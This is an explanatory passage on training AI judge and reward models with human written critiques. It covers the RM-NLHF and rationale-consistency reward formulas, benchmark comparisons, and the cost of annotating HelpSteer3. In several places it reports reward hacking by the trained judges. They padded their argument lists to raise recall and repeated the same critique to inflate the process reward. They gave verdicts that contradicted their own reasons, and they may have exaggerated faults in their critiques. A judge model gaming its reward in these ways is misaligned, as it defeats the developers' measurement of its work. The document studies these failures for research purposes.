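This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, while the Bradley-Terry model, built from the same starting model, prompts and answers, scored 78.5% and 68.9%. However, Wang and colleagues gave this model, but not the Bradley-Terry model, the principle that best described each category of test question. When they supplied "accuracy of information" every time instead, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. Another model, trained only on whether the annotators had rated an answer helpful, scored 79.9% and 71.4%. With that fixed principle, training on the principles extracted from the written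 comments therefore added two points on RM-Bench over the helpfulness ratings alone, and nothing on JudgeBench.

The team also trained a version, starting from Qwen3-32B, that reasons before answering "Yes" or "No". It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, which both mainly test correctness. The team built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 comparisons, to also test other qualities, such as clarity and lack of repetition. There the reasoning version scored 83.8%, compared with 91.6% for the version that answers without reasoning first and 89.5% for the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give correctness too much weight.

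Training Qwen3-32B as a policy with the reasoning version as the reward model raised its Arena Hard v2 score from 44.0 to 55.6, while training it with the Bradley-Terry model raised the score only to 47.5. The gap can't be attributed to the written comments alone, because the reasoning version also generated long reasoning and came from the same starting model as the policy. Shared lineage between reward model and policy made a large difference in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

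Someone also has to name the relevant principle before the model can score an answer. In an appendix to the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues use an idealized model of preference to explain why this is limiting. Each answer has a list of qualities z, each comparison has a list of weights w for how much those qualities matter, and the better answer is the one with the larger w·z. A label shows only which total was larger. The weights change from pair to pair. Factual accuracy, for example, may decide a history question but hardly matter in a role-play. Developers can fix the weights in advance for tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, but not for open conversation. A judge's critique can state which qualities mattered for a given pair, and that critique can be checked against a human one.

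### Rewarding agreement with the human critique

In RM-NLHF, the judge writes a critique and a verdict as usual, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini compares the critique with the human one. It is instructed to count only key arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer, so praise for Response A's detail can't match praise for Response B's. Each of the judge's arguments can match only once.

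The scorer then computes F1, the combination of precision and recall introduced earlier. With the fractions cleared, it is

F1 = 2 × matches / (human arguments + judge's arguments)

and the process reward is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the human critique contains two key arguments and the judge gives three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4, so the judge's critique earns no credit.

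| The judge's critique | Its arguments | Matches | F1 | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reason and two others | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One human reason and one other | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One human reason alone | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both human reasons and one other | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |

A model can earn the credit either by finding the second reason the human gave or by deleting everything except the first. The reward therefore favors short critiques, even when the deleted arguments were true.

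In the earlier example about the French Revolution, the human critic's only argument was that Response B gets the history wrong. The judge's critique omitted that argument, so its F1 is 0 even though its verdict was right. A critique that mentioned both the historical errors and the better structure would have one match and an F1 of 0.67.

The total reward combines the critique with the verdict:

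- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × process reward if the verdict is right

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the critique counts. Suppose the judge writes four outputs for one pair. All four have the right verdict, but only two have sound critiques. Under the outcome reward, each output gets 1, so every advantage is zero. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the outputs with sound critiques get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Training on pairs that the judge already gets right every time can therefore still improve its critiques.

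The size of λ makes no difference in this group. With λ = 0.1 the standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, and because GRPO divides by it, the advantages are again +1 and −1. A small λ therefore doesn't protect the judge from a mistaken scorer on easy pairs. The size of λ matters only when the group also contains wrong verdicts.

During training, the judge soon learned to raise these scores without writing better critiques. Wang and colleagues had first rewarded recall alone, the share of human arguments that the judge found. Adding an argument can raise recall but never lower it, so the judge learned to list more arguments. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. F1 penalizes this padding. A judge that lists twelve arguments, two of which match the only two human arguments, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.29.

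Long runs with F1 failed differently. Outputs became far too long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers found that the judge was writing the same critique repeatedly, which should not have raised its score under the one-match rule. The scorer may have counted repeats as separate matches, or the fault may have been in MetaRM, which was also used in these runs and predicts the process reward for pairs without human critiques. The researchers added a first step to the scorer's instructions that sets F1 to zero if a critique makes the same point several times. This blocks the repetition they had seen, but it relies on the same scorer to recognize a point repeated in different words.

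### Rewarding the most important reasons first

In the rationale-consistency study, Wang and colleagues split all of HelpSteer3's critiques into checklists of separate faults before training, using the same procedure they had used to measure rationale consistency. These checklists stay fixed during training, whereas the scorer in RM-NLHF has to pick out the human critic's key arguments again for every output.

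In one of their examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Response 1 says that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains the difference between a metaphor and a literal claim. Response 2 describes Howe's career and says that no source supports the story. The annotators preferred Response 2, and the checklist lists three faults in Response 1: it gives no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, it never directly denies the hypnosis, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant.

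The judge lists its reasons from most to least important and then gives its verdict. A small Qwen model matches the reasons to the checklist one to one, and the reward is average precision, a measure that search engineers use to rate a ranked list of results:

average precision = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

The precision at a given position is the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match a human reason. The order of the list therefore matters, unlike with F1. Here are some cases with two human reasons and three from the judge.

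| Where the matches stand in the judge's list | Calculation | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1/1) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Third | (1/3) / 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| First and second | (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second and third | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

A judge that lists trivial points before the right reasons can raise its reward by reordering the list. The reward is also graded, so a judge whose only match is third on its list still gets partial credit, whereas the 0.5 threshold in RM-NLHF would give it none.

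Wang and colleagues print four reasons that GPT-5 gave for the Thatcher pair. The first, third and fourth match the checklist, so its average precision would be (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.81. The second reason, which has no match, is that Response 1 jumps to Geoffrey Howe and overlooks Douglas Hurd, a real minister of Thatcher's. One of the annotators had noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the splitting step dropped the remark as extraneous. If GPT-5 had been in training, the unmatched reason would have lowered its reward by almost a fifth, even though an annotator had partly made the same point.

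Adding reasons to the end of the list never lowers average precision, though it can lower F1. A judge that lists both matching reasons first scores 1.00 whether it stops there or adds ten more. A late match still raises the score slightly. For example, a second match in twelfth place adds (2/12)/2, or 0.08. Judges therefore still have some incentive to pad the list, though much less than under recall.

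Since the checklists contain only faults, praise for the better answer earns no reward unless it also criticizes the other answer. This probably explains part of the change in the trained judge's critiques: most reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other after outcome-only training, but only 0.05% did under the new reward.

### Why a wrong verdict earns nothing

Both studies give no credit for good reasons when the verdict is wrong. RM-NLHF does this in the formula above, and the rationale-consistency study multiplies the two parts:

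total reward = average precision × outcome reward

Wang and colleagues also tried using average precision alone as the reward. The judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own list of reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. Multiplying average precision by the outcome reward links the verdict to the reasons again.

Another reason RM-NLHF gives no credit to critiques behind wrong verdicts is that the scorer makes mistakes. In a small test, gpt-5-mini misjudged about one critique in seven. Suppose that error rate is the same for sound and flawed critiques. About 56% of the correct verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge had sound critiques, so roughly 12% of the credits for correct verdicts would go to flawed critiques. Sound critiques are uncommon behind wrong verdicts. If they make up 5%, then 76% of the credits given there would go to flawed critiques.

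When Wang and colleagues removed the rule and gave credit for critiques regardless of the verdict, a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.8%. The two runs looked alike at first, but later in training, the critiques from the judge without the rule stopped becoming more similar to the human ones and at times became less similar.

The two formulas differ in how they treat a lucky guess. Consider again the group of eight outputs from the previous section, with four sound critiques, two lucky guesses and two wrong verdicts. Suppose that each sound critique passes the F1 threshold and has an average precision of 0.5, and that the guesses match nothing. GRPO then gives these advantages:

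| Outputs | Outcome reward | RM-NLHF, λ = 0.5 | Average precision × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right verdicts with sound critiques | +0.58 | +0.82 | +1.00 |
| Two right verdicts with flawed critiques | +0.58 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Two wrong verdicts | −1.73 | −1.63 | −1.00 |

In this group, RM-NLHF's reward neither encourages nor discourages the lucky guesses (with λ = 1 it would mildly discourage them, at −0.30), while the product treats them the same as wrong verdicts. Judges trained with either reward were more accurate than judges trained on outcomes alone, but neither team tried the other's formula, so it is unclear which treatment works better.

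Which correction is better depends on how complete the human critiques are. If they contain every reason that matters, the product is better, because a right verdict without a matching reason is then a guess. But annotators can leave out valid reasons, and a judge that picks the right answer for one of those gets zero under the product, the same as for picking the wrong answer. If none of its eight outputs for a pair matches the checklist, every reward is zero and the judge doesn't even learn from the preference label. With RM-NLHF's reward, the judge still learns the label on such a pair, so less is lost when an annotator omits a reason.

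## How much do human critiques improve a judge and the models it trains?

The fairest way to measure what critiques add is to train two copies of a model on the same pairs and preference labels, but add the critiques to the training data of only one. If that copy gives better verdicts, or trains better policies, the critiques probably helped.

### Same pairs and labels, with and without critiques

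In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues ran this comparison with two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained each model in two separate runs, each a single pass over the HelpSteer3 training pairs. One run used only the outcome reward, and the other added a reward for agreeing with the human critique. On the validation pairs, both models did better with the critiques from about step 70 until the end of training.

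The paper shows these results as curves without final figures, but a larger run indicates the size of the improvement. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on HelpSteer3 and several other datasets got 73.8% of the HelpSteer3 validation pairs right with the critique reward and 71.3% without it. The validation pairs and the critiques come from the same pool of annotators, so the judge may partly have learned what these particular people care about.

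In the rationale-consistency study, Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models as judges on HelpSteer3 and tested them on other benchmarks. They varied only the reward, using either the outcome reward alone or the outcome reward multiplied by the score for matching human reasons.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
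| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. The larger model, which has the best scores, gains 2.2 and 6.3 points. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so 6.3 points means 22 more correct verdicts. That is a sizeable gain, but a second training run could easily change it by a few points.

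Most of the larger model's gains were in chat and code. On RM-Bench, its chat score rose from 68.7% to 74.9% and its code score from 81.3% to 84.4%, while its mathematics and safety scores hardly changed. On JudgeBench, it got 40 of the 42 code pairs right, up from 32. The researchers' explanation is that labels alone don't give a judge a reliable idea of what makes code correct. By contrast, training NVIDIA's judge to imitate annotators' written reasons made it worse at mathematics and code.

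The two runs had almost identical outcome rewards during training, so the critiques did not help the judge fit the labels of its training pairs. They seem to have affected what it learned from those pairs, and this made a difference on new ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, with different weights on the reasons.

| Weight on the reasons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
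|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome reward only) | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 0.2 | 84.7 | 78.9 |
| 0.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| 0.8 | 87.8 | 83.1 |

JudgeBench accuracy rises with every increase in the weight. This trend is better evidence that the critiques cause the gain than a comparison of any two runs would be. RM-Bench accuracy shows no such trend until the last increase.

The sum with a weight of 0.8 beats the product on both tests, by about one point. The researchers still prefer the product, because the judge trained with the sum gave reasons that contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, against 0.9% with the product. They think the judge learned to maximize the two rewards separately. That may be right, but one would expect a judge rewarded only for its reasons to contradict itself most often, and that judge did so in only 7.8% of cases.

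Unlike the sum, RM-NLHF gives credit for good reasons only when the verdict is right. Dropping that rule lowered the RM-NLHF judge's average accuracy by only 0.6 points, based on the seven scores for the full method, which average 63.4%. Wang and colleagues print that average as 64.8%, which would make the drop two points. The rule probably does more to keep reasons and verdicts consistent than to improve accuracy.

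### Is it the human content that helps?

Whatever the critiques contain, a critique reward lets a judge also learn from pairs on which all eight of its verdicts are right. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, all eight are right on 43% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, since a judge tends to get easy pairs right every time. Some of the gains above could come from these additional pairs alone.

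*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to separating the two effects. Its method adds a helper model that writes a checklist for each pair and grades the judge's critique against it. The researchers kept 60,000 training pairs and their labels fixed, and trained the helper on 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. The judge received graded rewards in every case, but its accuracy and critiques improved as the number of human critiques rose, which suggests that the human content matters. The result isn't conclusive, because a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into training examples for the helper. A helper with no human critiques therefore also lacked the stronger model's work.

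The same paper contains a disappointing result for RM-NLHF, which Li and colleagues re-ran on their 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques, and compared with the outcome reward on the same pairs.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Gemma3-12B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| RM-NLHF | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| EnGRICH | 77.1 | 77.7 |

With each model, RM-NLHF fell short by two pairs out of about 1,250, so it made no measurable difference. EnGRICH gained about two points, and removing only its reward for critiques cut that gain by about one point.

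Li and colleagues may have weakened RM-NLHF in their re-run by not dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step in the original method that they left out for all their judges. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, where every verdict is right but only half of the critiques are sound, the original method gives sound critiques an advantage of +1 and flawed ones −1, the same as it gives right and wrong verdicts in a group that is half right. Without the division, sound and flawed critiques get +0.25 and −0.25, while right and wrong verdicts get +0.5 and −0.5, so critiques count half as much as verdicts. EnGRICH did well without the division, so its omission can't be the whole explanation.

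### Copying critiques or rewarding agreement with them

Li and colleagues also trained two judges on only the 12,000 critiqued pairs. They trained one by imitation to write the human critique and then the verdict, and the other, which they call RC-GRPO, with the reward from the rationale-consistency study. The averages below cover seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average | Gemma3-12B, average | Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer3 | Gemma3-12B, HelpSteer3 |
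|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 | 72.07 | 71.29 |
| Imitation | 61.41 | 65.20 | 72.23 | 74.34 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 | 74.53 | 74.90 |

Imitation lowered Qwen3-4B's average score and raised Gemma3-12B's. The biggest changes were on RewardBench 2, where Qwen3-4B fell from 52.3% to 46.2% and Gemma3-12B rose from 44.1% to 52.9%. Gemma started lower there and had more room to improve. RC-GRPO beat imitation with both models, though Gemma's gain over imitation on HelpSteer3 itself was only half a point.

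A reward might work better than imitation for several reasons. HelpSteer3 critiques open with a set phrase that gives the verdict. If the training text keeps that phrase, a judge that copies it commits to a verdict before writing any reasons, so the reasons can't help it decide. The critiques leave out how the annotators checked the answers, which may also have hurt the judge NVIDIA trained to imitate them.

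A judge trained with a reward can reason in any way and at any length, as long as it arrives at the points the human made. It also learns from its own mistakes. Imitation trains it only on good critiques, so it never learns which of its habits lead to bad ones.

But the training settings could account for some of the difference. The imitating judge made three passes over the data at a learning rate 20 times higher than in the reinforcement learning runs. That is enough to make a small model forget things, and Qwen3-4B's lower scores on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench look a bit like forgetting. No judge was trained with the outcome reward on the same 12,000 pairs, so it's unclear how much of RC-GRPO's advantage comes from the critiques and how much from reinforcement learning.

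RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every pair, so it trained on only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs, with about a fifth as many updates. This makes it unfair to compare its scores with those of judges trained on the full set. On average, it scored 0.8 points below the outcome reward with Gemma3-12B and less than 0.1 below with Qwen3-4B. The near tie could mean that critiques made up for the 48,000 missing pairs, or that the outcome-reward judge gained very little from those pairs.

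### How the judge's own critiques change

Training with critiques changes what a judge writes. In the rationale-consistency study, the combined reward raised the judge's agreement with human reasons on HelpSteer3 from 25% to 37%, whereas the outcome reward lowered it. Wang and colleagues say the HelpSteer3 checklists were used for both training and evaluation, so some of that gain may come from pairs the judge had already seen.

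The gain was much smaller on the creative-writing pairs, where agreement rose from 23.9% to 25.3%, but the outcome reward had lowered agreement there by seven points. This suggests that on unfamiliar material, the critiques mostly kept the judge's reasons from getting worse and improved them only slightly.

The researchers also measured how many of the judge's reasons pointed to something specific in an answer, such as the line where an error occurs. Before training, 93.6% did. Training with the outcome reward lowered the share to 45.4%, as vague statements such as "the code has a logical error" became more common. Training with the combined reward raised it to 98.7%.

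RM-NLHF gave the judge a wider vocabulary. On the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, Wang and colleagues counted 4,436 distinct adjectives and verbs in the critiques written by the judge trained with critiques, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained the same way but with only the outcome reward. The critique-trained judge more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated", while the outcome-only judge relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful".

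The researchers take this as a sign of more specific feedback, and it probably is. But the words that increased most were "unusable" and "critical". The scoring model counted only decisive arguments, and calling a fault "critical" makes the argument sound decisive, so some of the new vocabulary may be exaggeration that the reward encouraged.

Correct verdicts also came with flawed critiques less often. Wang and colleagues found a lower rate of this for their judge than for others of similar size. In EnGRICH, when Li and colleagues removed the critique reward, the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 28.1% to 34.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.1% to 25.8% for Gemma3-12B. These improvements are real but unsurprising, since the judges were trained on a reward much like this measure.

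An example from the rationale-consistency study shows that such a measure can give credit for an explanation that conflicts with the human one. A user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that converts Python 2 code to Python 3, from adding certain imports. Response A recommends an option called `--no-imports`, which the human checklist calls incorrect or nonexistent. The outcome-only judge praised the option as correct and matched none of the human points. The judge trained with critiques scored 75% for the pair. It was right to object to the option, but its reason was that the option disables only a different kind of import, which assumes that the option exists.

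### Choosing and revising answers

A better test of a judge is whether its verdicts and critiques help with another task. The simplest such task is best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and the judge picks one. Wang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to mathematics problems (MATH-500), programming problems (HumanEval+) and difficult chat prompts (Arena-Hard v2).

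In another test, on revision, both judges critiqued the same two answers. Google's gemini-2.5-pro then combined the answers into a new one, with instructions to change only what the critique called for.

| Use of the judge | Judge's reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.9 | 77.1 | 3.4 |
| Picks from 2 answers | Outcome | 63.7 | 76.3 | 3.7 |
| Picks from 2 answers | With critiques | 64.9 | 77.0 | 3.6 |
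| Picks from 8 answers | Outcome | 66.0 | 75.0 | 4.3 |
| Picks from 8 answers | With critiques | 67.6 | 86.0 | 4.6 |
| Critiques for revision | Outcome | 67.0 | 82.3 | 6.6 |
| Critiques for revision | With critiques | 68.4 | 87.2 | 7.0 |

Training with critiques helped most on programming. Choosing among eight programs for each HumanEval+ problem, the judge trained with critiques was right 86% of the time and the outcome-only judge 75%, a gap of 18 of the 164 problems. A random choice would be right about 77% of the time, so the outcome-only judge did no better than chance and perhaps slightly worse, and having more answers to choose from did not help it. On mathematics the critique-trained judge's advantage was between one and two points throughout, and on Arena-Hard the differences are too small to mean much.

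In the revision test, both judges critiqued the same answers and the same editor, gemini-2.5-pro, revised them, so the difference between the judges' results reflects their critiques. That difference was 1.4 points in mathematics and 4.9 points (eight problems) in programming. The improvement over the original answers is harder to interpret, because gemini-2.5-pro is much stronger than the model that wrote them and may have fixed errors that the critiques did not mention.

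Li and colleagues avoided that problem by having the model that wrote the answers also edit them. They did this with Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B on the same three kinds of task. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than critiques from the judges trained with the outcome reward, RC-GRPO or RM-NLHF. But each judge chose which two of eight answers to critique, so a judge could do well by choosing good answers even if its critiques added little.

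### Training a policy

Judges are used mainly to train policies, and the results there differ widely. The rationale-consistency study used its two 30B judges to train copies of a lightly instruction-tuned Qwen model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy's score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the outcome-only judge and to 69.1% with the judge trained on critiques. On the hard prompts, it rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2%, respectively. The margins of error are about two points, so the critique-trained judge has a clear advantage only on creative writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts contain many small requirements, such as a word limit or an element the story must include, which a careless judge fails to check.

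In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. For each prompt, the judge ranked the policy's answers in a double-elimination tournament, and each answer's final rank determined its reward. When the two policies were compared directly on Arena-Hard v2, the one trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52.33% of the comparisons, lost 39.41% and tied the rest. Its answers were also shorter, so it did not win by writing longer answers.

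Li and colleagues copied this procedure with Gemma3-12B as the judge and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the policy.

| Judge's training | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 15.24 | 39.63 | 84.84 |
| Outcome reward | 19.19 | 40.54 | 83.73 |
| RC-GRPO | 18.87 | 40.21 | 83.55 |
| RM-NLHF | 19.74 | 40.43 | 84.10 |
| EnGRICH | 21.43 | 42.80 | 87.06 |

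RM-NLHF's advantage over the outcome reward has almost disappeared. EnGRICH did best on all three tests, and its policy was the only one to improve on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

The gap between the studies looks larger than it is because they report their scores differently. RM-NLHF's own test compared two policies directly, while an ordinary Arena-Hard score is a win rate against a fixed reference. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough conversion. A policy with win rate p against the reference has strength ln(p / (1 − p)), and the logistic function σ converts the difference between two policies' strengths into the expected win rate of the first over the second. For the re-run of RM-NLHF, the strengths are −1.403 and −1.438, so the expected win rate is σ(0.035), or 50.9%.

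| Comparison with the outcome-only judge's policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Rationale-consistency study, creative writing | 57.8% |
| Rationale-consistency study, hard prompts | 53.3% |
| RM-NLHF, original test (measured, ties count as half) | 56.5% |
| RM-NLHF, re-run | 50.9% |
| RC-GRPO, re-run | 49.5% |
| EnGRICH | 53.5% |

Every method has at most a modest effect on this scale. The gap between 56.5% and 50.9% for RM-NLHF is still unexplained, and the two setups differ in several ways.

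The measured gain depends heavily on the grader. Wang and colleagues used four models to compare their policies. The RM-NLHF policy led by 23 points under Gemini-3-pro, but by less than six under qwen3-max-thinking and kimi-k2.5. With either of those two as the only grader, its win rate would have been about 53%. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader and scored only the creative-writing prompts.

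The two tests also used different models. The judge and the policy shared a starting model in the original test, but the re-run paired a Gemma judge with a Qwen policy. The RewardBench 2 experiments showed that such mismatches can badly hurt policy training, at least with scalar reward models. The original policy also started out much weaker, scoring 3.4% on Arena-Hard v2, so it may have had more room to improve with a better judge.

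The simplest explanation is that RM-NLHF did not produce a better judge in the re-run. In the original experiments, it raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 2.6 points, and the policy improved too. In the re-run, the Gemma judge was no more accurate than its outcome-only counterpart, so there was little reason to expect a better policy. The critiques may have failed to help this judge because the re-run used 60,000 training pairs instead of 164,000 and a version of GRPO that gave the critiques less weight. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than a rival's, and neither reports repeated training runs that would show how much the results vary by chance.

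## What do human critiques cost to collect and use?

Whether a gain of two or three points justifies collecting critiques depends on their cost. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's papers explain how the vendors set pay. Their accounts of the annotation give no hourly rate, time per task or total cost, but they describe the work in enough detail for a rough estimate.

### How annotators made HelpSteer3

The vendor Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for the general, STEM and code pairs, and another vendor, Translated, did so for the multilingual pairs. Wang and colleagues report that more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part, including those who edited answers. About 6,400 people made the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. STEM annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to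 be fluent in the language.

Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the expertise required and the local cost of living, while active annotators at Translated earn at least their local minimum wage. Specialist work did not necessarily cost more per hour than general work, because the annotators lived in different countries. Wang and colleagues report that 57% of the annotators for general pairs were in the United States, compared with 25% for code pairs, where another 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt.

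Recruiting and screening annotators probably added a good deal to the cost, since each annotator gave only about 19 judgments on average. The dataset has about 121,000 judgments, three for each of 40,476 pairs.

For each pair, an annotator first checked whether the task was usable, and skipped it if, for example, it contained personal data or asked for medical advice. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They also wrote a comment of 50 to 250 words on each answer, chose the better answer, and wrote the short comparison. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model.

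Wang and colleagues excluded from HelpSteer3 conversations of more than 4,000 words and prompts that called for answers of more than 2,000 words. The vendors' contracts did not cover such long tasks because they take annotators more effort. The dataset therefore lacks the tasks for which critiques would cost the most.

### Discarded work and agreement

Wang and colleagues collected up to five annotations per pair but kept only the three closest, so up to two-fifths of the annotations for a pair went unused. They also dropped a pair if any annotator found neither answer valid, or if the three closest scores were still more than two points apart. They don't report how many pairs they dropped for these reasons.

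To measure agreement on the scores that remained, they used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. HelpSteer3-Preference scored 0.890 overall, with 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and just under 0.9 for each of the other domains. Given the spread of the scores, 0.890 means that two annotators' scores typically differed by about one point. But the team calculated kappa after discarding outliers and disputed pairs, so it overstates how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

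Kappa also measures agreement only on scores, and annotators can give the same score for different reasons. The closest thing to a measure of agreement on reasons comes from NVIDIA's RLBFF experiment, described earlier, which reduced the long comments to short principles. Only about 8% of the principles were similar to one from every other annotator. This figure understates agreement, since a similarity filter can miss a match when two people describe the same fault in different words. Still, it suggests that a second or third annotator's comments often add new reasons, while their labels mostly confirm the first annotator's.

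### Does writing the reasons cost much extra?

In the rationale-consistency study, Wang and colleagues argue that collecting reasons adds no burden beyond having annotators organize them into separate points with evidence. They say careful annotation projects already ask for reasons because people who must justify a choice examine the answers more closely, and they cite the HelpSteer papers for this.

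The argument is plausible, but HelpSteer3 can't confirm it because all of its annotators had to write reasons. A test would need a second group who gave only labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers, and don't mention the written reasons.

In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues say the opposite, that critiques are expensive and good ones are hard to get. They cite only the HelpSteer3-Preference paper for this, so their claim isn't based on a known price either. Their own training data is better evidence that critiques are scarce, since only 36,255 of its 164,062 pairs (22%) came with human critiques. Li and colleagues also designed EnGRICH for data where only some pairs have critiques, in their case 12,000 of 60,000.

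The cost of a critique depends on when the annotator writes it. Someone who has just compared two answers already knows why one is better and only has to write it down. Adding critiques to an existing set of labeled pairs costs more, because somebody has to read every conversation and both answers again. This second case is more common, since most preference datasets contain only labels.

The cost also depends on how much text a training method needs. For each pair of answers in HelpSteer3, an annotator wrote about 1,090 characters on average, made up of a 438-character comment on each answer and a 215-character comparison of the two. The comparison is about a fifth of the total, and about a fifth of the comparison is a set opening phrase.

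The rationale-consistency study used the long comments too. In one of its examples, a user asks which season of the television series *Continuum* shows people having their minds wiped for failing to pay taxes. In the short comparisons, as Wang and colleagues print them, the annotators say little more than that Response 1 is accurate and concise. The checklist for the pair is much more specific:

- Response 1 includes an irrelevant detail about a character's father.
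- Response 2 invents an investigation into mysterious deaths.
- Response 2 claims without support that the mind-wiping was a way to collect debts.
- Response 2 is wordy and confusing, and keeps returning to "social control".

All four points come from the long comments. If the project had paid only for short comparisons, a judge would have had almost nothing to match for this pair. The claim that reasons add no burden is therefore easier to accept for a one-sentence justification than for the text the study used.

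Requiring more writing can also give annotators a motive to overlook problems. Wang and colleagues saw something similar among the people who edited HelpSteer3's answers, some of whom ignored the comments they had received and made their own changes. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They say this is likely because an editor who accepts a serious criticism has to do a lot of rewriting, while a commenter can raise it without any extra work. An annotator who has to document every fault with evidence might likewise find fewer faults, though nobody tested this in HelpSteer3.

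### How much of the writing is usable?

CW-Atomic, the creative-writing test set from the rationale-consistency study, took a lot of work to build and yielded few usable critiques. Wang and colleagues took requests for popular science articles, film reviews, essays and fiction from online logs. People and language models wrote the answers, and three annotators compared each pair.

On each form, the annotator chose the better text or declared a tie, explained the decision in one to five sentences, and listed at least two strengths and two weaknesses of each text. Each of these eight or more points needed evidence, such as a quotation or a plot event. Annotators could not simply call a text worse or "illogical" without identifying where the problem occurred.

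The annotators completed this form three times for each of 350 examples, or 1,050 times in all. After the researchers removed examples on which annotators disagreed, 207 (59%) remained, so each usable example took about five completed forms. However, Wang and colleagues write in an appendix that review and aggregation rules resolved the disagreements, so it is unclear why the other 143 examples were dropped.

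This loss rate may be unusually high. People disagree more about fiction and film reviews than about code, and a strict filter makes more sense for a small test set than for training data. HelpSteer3 used a looser rule, which allowed scores up to two points apart.

The surviving forms still needed cleaning, so Google's Gemini-3-Flash merged repeated points, resolved conflicts and removed vague remarks. In one example, two articles describe an experiment in which a device called Oz let people see a new color. The annotators pointed out that one article mistook the device for a person, "Professor Oz", named the wrong journal and invented a research institute. Gemini-3-Flash kept these points and dropped a remark that the other article had "higher overall quality". The instructions were to judge the writing and not the facts, but the annotators evidently gave more weight to the factual errors.

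HelpSteer3's critiques vary in quality too. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to split the annotators' reasons into lists of points. They limited their HelpSteer3 test set to pairs with three to seven points because they found that very short or very long lists often came from poor feedback. They inspected 93 cases by hand and judged that the splitting was faithful, but this doesn't show whether the annotators' criticisms were correct.

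### The computing bill

Checking a verdict against a preference label takes almost no computation. Comparing the judge's critique with a human one requires another language model to read both, for every output the judge writes during training. In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues measured how much this slows each training step.

| Training method | 7B judge, seconds per step | 32B judge, seconds per step |
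|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 156 | 655 |
| RM-NLHF, in parallel | 196 | 766 |
| RM-NLHF, one stage after another | 289 | 874 |

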